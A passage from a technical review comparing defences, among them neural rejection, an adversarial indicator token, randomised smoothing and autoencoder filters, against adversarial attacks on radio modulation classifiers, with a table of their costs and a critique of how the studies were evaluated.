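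The system rejects 10% of clean recordings, so its 78.7% accuracy on clean data may not be comparable with the undefended network's 74.5%. If the 78.7% excludes the rejected recordings, the system correctly labelled only about 71% of all clean recordings.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, built the attack detector into the classifier. Their classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts the recording into patches, turns each into a vector and adds an extra vector, or token, that gathers information for the label. They added a second token that gathers evidence of an attack. They trained the model on clean and PGD-attacked recordings, with nine tenths of the loss assigned to telling the two apart.

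The FGSM-like, PGD and BIM attacks were designed to fool the label and the indicator together. On RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, the indicator caught 80% of PGD attacks at a PSR of about −20 dB and 68% at about −10 dB. At the higher PSR, attacks on the other defences tested, including an adversarially trained transformer and neural rejection, succeeded almost every time.

These rates are in doubt because the pseudocode for the PGD attack conflicts with the accompanying description. In the pseudocode, each step raises the loss for the answer "attacked", which helps the perturbation escape detection. In the description, each step raises the loss for "clean", which would make the attack easier to detect. The test needs to be repeated with published attack code before anyone relies on the result.

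Counting rejections as successes also favours these defences. At the higher strength, the indicator caught 68% of the attacks and 32% succeeded, so the classifier correctly labelled almost none of the attacked recordings that the indicator let through. A warning may be enough for an eavesdropper who only wants to avoid wasting effort on decoding, but if a spectrum monitor needs the modulation type, an attack that causes a rejection has still worked. Filtering, unlike rejection, is meant to recover the label.

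### Costs compared with an autoencoder filter

| Defence | Attacker in the radio tests | Effect on clean signals | Computation | Retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder or similar filter | Usually knew only the classifier | From a small loss to tens of points, depending on filter strength and signal types | Train the filter once; one extra pass per recording | No |
| Adversarial training | Knew all parameters | Loss of 8 to 25 points in *SafeAMC* with training at −20 dB | About five times ordinary training; nothing extra in operation | Yes |
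| Randomised smoothing | Any attacker, within the certified radius; unclear for the filtered version's measured accuracy | Slight gain with weak noise, loss with strong noise | 20 to 10,000 passes per recording | Usually, on noisy copies |
| Denoised smoothing | Apparently untested with a trained denoiser | Unknown for radio | As above, plus the denoiser on every copy | No |
| Neural rejection | Knew all parameters and the rejection rule | 10% of clean recordings rejected | 2.43 s per 1,000 recordings, against 0.21 s for a plain transformer | A new final stage, and usually the network too |
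| Indicator token | Knew all parameters and the rejection rule, but the attack's description is inconsistent | No separate figure | 0.21 s per 1,000 recordings | Yes |

The accuracies behind these rows can't be ranked because the studies used different signals and perturbation strengths. The attackers' knowledge differs even more, and it probably differs even within Liu and colleagues' comparison of their flow-matching denoiser with adversarial training. A filter with 80% accuracy against an attacker who ignores it may protect less than an adversarially trained network with 30% accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about it.

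The filter's clearest advantage is that it can protect a classifier its owner can't retrain, such as one bought as a finished product. Adversarial training can preserve this advantage if the defender has access to the classifier's gradients. The defender could compute each training attack on the combined system $C(F(x))$ and update only the filter. The filter would then learn from perturbations designed to get past it, whereas the denoising autoencoders described earlier learned only from noise or from attacks on the classifier alone.
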